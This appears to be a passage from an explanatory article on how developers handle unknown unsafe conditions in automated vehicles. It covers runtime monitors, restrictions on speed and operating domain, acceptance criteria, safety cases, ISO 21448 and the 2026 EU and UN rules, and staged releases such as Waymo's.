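Random noise was the easiest anomaly for the monitor to detect on WRN-28, but on VGG16 the monitor was almost useless against it, even though noise looks nothing like a photograph. A developer who tested WRN-28 only with noise would report nearly perfect performance, although the same monitor raises false alarms on almost half of the normal images when it has to catch anomalous photographs. A coverage figure therefore applies only to the monitor, model and set of anomalies tested.

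SMIRK's monitor rejected all the simple shapes in its tests, such as cubes and cones, but this is weak evidence that it would reject deer or smoke. When Borg and colleagues gave the monitor the whole camera image, it showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog but could not pick out the shapes. They therefore limited it to the area around each detection, which made it better at rejecting shapes but removed most of the background in which fog would show. They also switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

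Adding monitors helps only if they miss different errors. Two monitors that each catch 90% of errors together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

### What lower speed gains

Driving more slowly reduces the harm from a late detection whatever caused the delay. Suppose a car detects an obstacle only 20 metres ahead, takes half a second to react, and then brakes at 7 m/s², the value in BMW's example:

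| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | Hits the obstacle at 39 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | Hits the obstacle at 11 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 14 m | Stops 6 m short |

If the car never detects the obstacle, it will hit the obstacle without slowing down, but at 40 km/h it has less than half the kinetic energy it would have at 60 km/h.

Restrictions reduce availability, meaning how often people can use the system. In the example of the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues found that speed was the main factor in the risk, but they rejected a lower general speed limit because it would have made the system unavailable too often. The blocking vehicles came from a congested lane alongside, so the team instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. This solved the example's problem and reduced availability only slightly. But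 it helps mainly in similar situations, whereas a general speed limit also gives the car more time in situations that nobody has thought of.

### What a narrower domain gains

Developers can also exclude whole groups of conditions, which removes many unlisted combinations at once. The traffic-jam system in Werling and colleagues' example works only on German motorways, and not in rain, near roadworks or once the jam clears. In the earlier example with 20 factors of five values each, allowing only two values for ten of the factors cuts the number of combinations about 9,500-fold, to about 10 billion. A narrower domain is therefore easier to test but may still be far too large to test completely.

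A restriction can also work before anyone repairs the fault, as when Waymo took its cars off the freeways. Passengers lost all freeway trips, although the cars had trouble with only a few closures.

Restricting a system's operating domain may improve its safety relative to human drivers by less than it first appears. An acceptance criterion that requires the system to cause less harm than human drivers must compare the two in the same restricted domain. Werling and colleagues point out that human drivers may also have fewer accidents there, which would make the criterion stricter.

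### Recognising the edge of the domain

Restricting the conditions in which a machine may operate works only if the machine can detect when it leaves them. A rule against entering roadworks did not help the Waymo cars in Phoenix, which failed to recognise the ramp-closure signs. This detection often depends on perception, so the weakness that makes a condition dangerous can also stop the car from detecting that it has entered that condition.

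*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) turns the limits into measurable bounds that a car can check as it drives. For an automated parking system, it divides rain into ranges by centimetres per hour, fog by visibility in metres, light by lux, and speed by kilometres per hour. The car compares current values with these bounds and combines the result with other evidence into a running estimate of how reliable its object detector is.

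They also refine the bounds automatically from simulated runs, which can produce odd rules. One places the car inside its domain in heavy rain when visibility is at most 2,615 metres, but outside it when visibility is better. Engineers would need to investigate such a rule before letting a car rely on it.

Operating limits based on effects, such as reduced visibility, cover more unknown conditions than limits based on causes, such as fog. A check for fog may not detect smoke, but a check on the sensors' current range would react to both. It would not react to a picture of a child on the road surface, because the picture doesn't change visibility.

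When BMW's example system recognises that the car is leaving its domain, it asks the driver to take over and, if the driver does not respond, stops the car in its lane. Frequent stops on a motorway are themselves dangerous, so false alarms can add risk. Werling and colleagues therefore propose that a dedicated team analyse every such stop in the fleet around the clock. If unexpected incidents cluster in one area or on one stretch of road, the company shuts the system down there immediately.

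## When is the remaining risk accepted for release?

Even with redundant sensors, monitors and a narrow operating domain, a car still carries some risk from conditions nobody has found, and someone has to decide whether it may drive on public roads. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context under society's moral concepts. Engineers can estimate the risk, but they cannot work out from their data what society should accept. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) write in *Risk Management Core* that setting the criterion for acceptable risk involves negotiation across society, and they leave that step out of their engineering framework.

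### Joining the evidence

Developers use a safety case to justify accepting the remaining risk. Many draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links claims to their evidence and to the assumptions they depend on. For unknown triggering conditions, the top claim might be that they add an acceptably small risk when the vehicle drives in one city at up to 60 km/h. Supporting claims could cover how often road tests still reveal new conditions, which errors runtime monitors catch, and how quickly the company can stop the fleet.

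The notation does not specify how much confidence the evidence justifies in the top claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate this with the subjective logic described earlier. If the top claim requires several independent claims to all be true, their probabilities multiply, so three claims at 95% each give only 86%. Several pieces of evidence for the same claim reinforce each other only when they rest on different information. Two separate sets of 50 passed tests count as 100 tests, but two reports on the same 50 tests count as 50.

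Doubt about assumptions also lowers confidence in a claim. Suppose engineers are 95% confident in a claim if the test routes represent later driving, 40% confident if they don't, and 80% confident that they do. Their overall confidence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 84%. Better evidence about the routes could raise the 80% to 95%, which would bring overall confidence to 92%. If more tests on the same routes raised the original 95% to 99% instead, overall confidence would reach only 87%. This calculation helps engineers decide what to investigate next, even though the inputs are largely expert opinion.

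Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before each release, including predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules and cybersecurity. They consider it impossible at present to add up the risks from so many sources in a fully quantitative way, so the company weighs the twelve results by judgement rather than calculating a single figure.

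### Four reasons to accept a risk

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list four principles on which developers can base an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448:

- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** Developers keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
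- **Globally at least as good (GAMAB, from the French).** A new system must be, overall, at least as safe as the existing one.
- **Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM).** The starting point is the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 in 10,000 a year. The usual railway rule lets one technical system add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000, to a person's yearly risk.
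- **Positive risk balance.** The harm that the system prevents must outweigh the harm that it newly causes.

An invented example shows how much the verdicts can differ. A robotaxi company plans to drive 200 million km a year in a city, at an estimated 5 deaths per billion km, or one death a year. Taxi drivers there cause 4 deaths per billion km and private drivers cause 8. Most of the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves. The city's 500 road workers would account for 2% of the deaths. An extra sensor would prevent half the deaths for $2 million a year, and the city normally spends up to $10 million to prevent one death.

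| Principle | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 1.0 deaths a year, against 1.6 if passengers drove themselves | Accept |
| GAMAB, compared with taxis | 1.0 deaths a year, against 0.8 | Reject |
| MEM, for road workers | 4 in 100,000 a year, against a limit of 1 | Reject |
| ALARP | $4 million per death prevented, against $10 million | Fit the sensor first |

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of principle. If the passengers would otherwise have taken taxis, the risk balance becomes negative. In a city of a million residents, the average resident's added risk is 1 in a million, well within the MEM limit, but the road workers' risk is four times that limit.

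If unknown conditions add 4 deaths per billion km that the estimate left out, the robotaxis cause 1.8 deaths a year and also fail the risk balance, the only criterion they had met. ALARP has a practical advantage here because it requires an estimate of only the effect of one further measure, not the total risk. But nobody can calculate how many deaths a sensor would prevent in unidentified conditions.

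### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 deals with release in its last three clauses. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios and calls for two documents: the validation results for those scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk. Clause 12 covers evaluating whether the developers have achieved SOTIF and leads to a recommendation on release. Clause 13, added in 2022, covers what to observe in the field after customers start using the function, and how to evaluate and resolve the problems that come up.

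ISO 21448 allows qualitative acceptance criteria, so a developer need not put a number on the risk. In one of the standard's examples, engineers compare an unwanted steering correction with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to cope with. The annex with guidance on validation is informative, so developers don't have to follow it. Burton and McDermid criticise the standard for giving no guidance on setting a quantitative criterion for when few enough unknown triggering conditions remain. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and accept very different risks.

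Other documents fill some of the gaps. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and complements the older standards where a safety risk can come from a learned model. Abbaspour and colleagues show why developers shouldn't rely on ISO 26262 alone to decide which models matter for safety. In their example, a driver-assistance function wrongly classifies the road as suitable for hands-off driving. The ISO 26262 analysis gave this hazard the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 required an assessment of the residual risk for the same hazard.

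ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, concentrates on the safety case. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), UL 4600 treats an argument as valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data. Salem and colleagues add that UL 4600 also calls for any calculated incident probability to include a statement of confidence for the entire causal chain. This requirement is stricter than that of ISO 21448, and developers will find it hardest to meet for unlisted conditions.

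### Binding rules in 2026

EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria and derive the validation targets from them, and an approval authority assesses the result. Burton and McDermid cite the regulation for a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 million hours of driving without a failure, according to the formula for failure-free driving.

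The EU has so far limited exposure through its small-series scheme, under which companies may register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car at that speed stops in about 9 metres.

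For valet parking, the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios. The listed tests place the "smallest relevant object" behind a curve, on a ramp and in a parking space, among other positions. But the manufacturer specifies that object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The tests may not include a person with a smaller outline, such as a child lying on the ground, unless the authority demands that scenario.

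*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation that other countries can build into their own law. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

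Under the January draft, a system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This resembles GAMAB with a more demanding comparison, because average crash rates include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo uses a similar reference in its collision tests, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Such a benchmark works well for a car cutting in, but it is harder to apply to a picture of a child on the road, which a careful human would hardly mistake for a real child.

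US federal practice still relies on voluntary guidance before release and on recalls afterwards. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on an update of its guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and work zones. GlobalAutoRegs lists the comment period as open until 31 July 2027. States can intervene sooner, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

### Who decides inside the company

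Where no authority approves a release in advance, the company's own procedure is the main safeguard. At Waymo, each of its twelve release criteria has an owner who writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The company sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit a disappointing result. No single criterion automatically blocks a release, but Favarò and colleagues report that single events have stopped entire deployments.

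One criterion in Waymo's review deals directly with unknown conditions. Reviewers examine how well the company has covered foreseeable scenarios with a high potential for injury. They also judge its ability to reduce the number of unknown scenarios, for instance from the rate at which new ones still appear. The Good–Turing estimate uses similar information, but Waymo describes this part of its review as a qualitative assessment of confidence.

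Favarò and colleagues publish none of the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. That is a fair reason for not proposing an industry standard yet, but without the targets, outsiders can check only whether Waymo has a sensible procedure, not whether a particular release should have passed.

### Arguing against the safety case

People who write a safety case usually want the product to pass, so they tend to collect evidence in its favour. *Reducing Risk in Safety Critical Systems through Early Safety Case Development* (2026) makes this criticism of conventional safety cases, which consist mostly of statements of success. In a dialectic safety case, reviewers also record doubts about the case. They investigate each doubt and either dismiss it with reasons or refine it into a specific counter-claim, called a defeater. The developers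 must then refute the defeater, change the system or argument, or openly accept any remaining doubt.

Suppose a developer claims that its cars keep out of fire scenes and cites 500 successful tests as evidence. A reviewer notices that every test scene had cones around it. The counter-claim is that a car may arrive before firefighters have placed the cones, as the Zoox car did in Las Vegas. The 500 results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim as worded. The developer can test scenes without cones or restrict the claim to scenes with them.

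Waymo has people other than the owners of the twelve methods write its safety case, to find such defeaters and to reduce confirmation bias. Another internal reviewer then checks their work. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes separate checks on the credibility of the arguments, the credibility of the evidence, and how the company carries out its methods. These reviewers are independent of the teams they assess, but all of them work for Waymo.

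One reasonable objection to any driverless car is that an unlisted condition may defeat all its sensors at once, and no test can refute it. Recording the objection at least prevents the developers from treating the absence of known problems as proof that there are none. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines why arguments about AI-based systems remain uncertain and how to extend conventional safety cases. It claims only that a combination of extensions may narrow the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

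### Releasing in stages

Developers can monitor an open doubt after release by tracking an indicator of it. For the fire-scene claim, they could count how often a car comes within 50 metres of an emergency scene without slowing down. Burton and McDermid recommend defining such indicators before deployment, with a baseline and a tolerance for each, and reporting some of them to the regulator. They prefer indicators that give warning before anyone is hurt, but concede that engineers may recognise many of these only after an incident.

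A staged release limits how many people are exposed while the company collects this evidence. Waymo's Safety Board can exclude difficult conditions such as denser fog from the operating domain, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, and decide how much of that mileage each city gets. The split between cities matters because two cities can get different amounts of rain even when both are within the permitted range.

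The company also needs a threshold for stopping the fleet. Suppose it predicted one dangerous near miss per 100,000 km at its release review, or five in 500,000 km. If it stops at 11 or more near misses over that distance, a fleet that performs as predicted has only a 1.4% chance of causing a false alarm. But if the true rate is twice the prediction, the company has only a 42% chance of noticing. After 5 million km, a threshold of 67 would have about the same false-alarm rate and would almost certainly reveal the doubling, but other road users would have been exposed to the more dangerous cars for ten times the distance.

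Small release stages are best for catching problems that are frequent or much worse than predicted. They will usually miss a condition that occurs once per 100 million km. Success in one stage gives little information about conditions that the company adds in the next, such as freeways or snow.

Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal for a separate regulator to monitor vehicles in use. If one manufacturer's cars exceeded the target, the regulator would work with that company on improvements. If all makes had the same problem, it would consider changing the rules. Burton and McDermid also consider prohibition legitimate where no suitable standard exists and a manufacturer cannot justify its alternative.

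### Who carries the risk of discovery?

Supporters of wide deployment argue that some conditions will appear only on public roads and at large scale, and that delay causes avoidable deaths if the cars are already safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, is sceptical of the claim that rules holding back robotaxis are in effect killing people. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that Zipper often treats all robotaxis as one group. Waymo's record is well documented, but most other companies have driven far too little to support a similar safety claim.

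The reply is right that a city should judge each company on its own record. A newcomer cannot use Waymo's crash rate as evidence of its own safety. That rate is a good reason to let Waymo's established service continue, but a weaker reason to allow new software or driving on a new kind of road.

Opponents object that pedestrians, cyclists and road workers never agreed to take part in the search. The company gains data and revenue, while a bystander may suffer the injury that reveals the fault. Human drivers also impose risks on people who haven't consented, so this objection is much weaker if the new cars reduce the risk to everyone, but not if they reduce the average risk while leaving one group, such as the road workers in the example, worse off.

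Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers could find the unknown unsafe conditions with less danger. A developer that hasn't used silent running and safety drivers extensively can't credibly say that only driverless operation will reveal the remaining conditions. But even a company that has exhausted both methods will discover some conditions only once its cars drive on public roads without a driver. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, accordingly calls the new UN rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.
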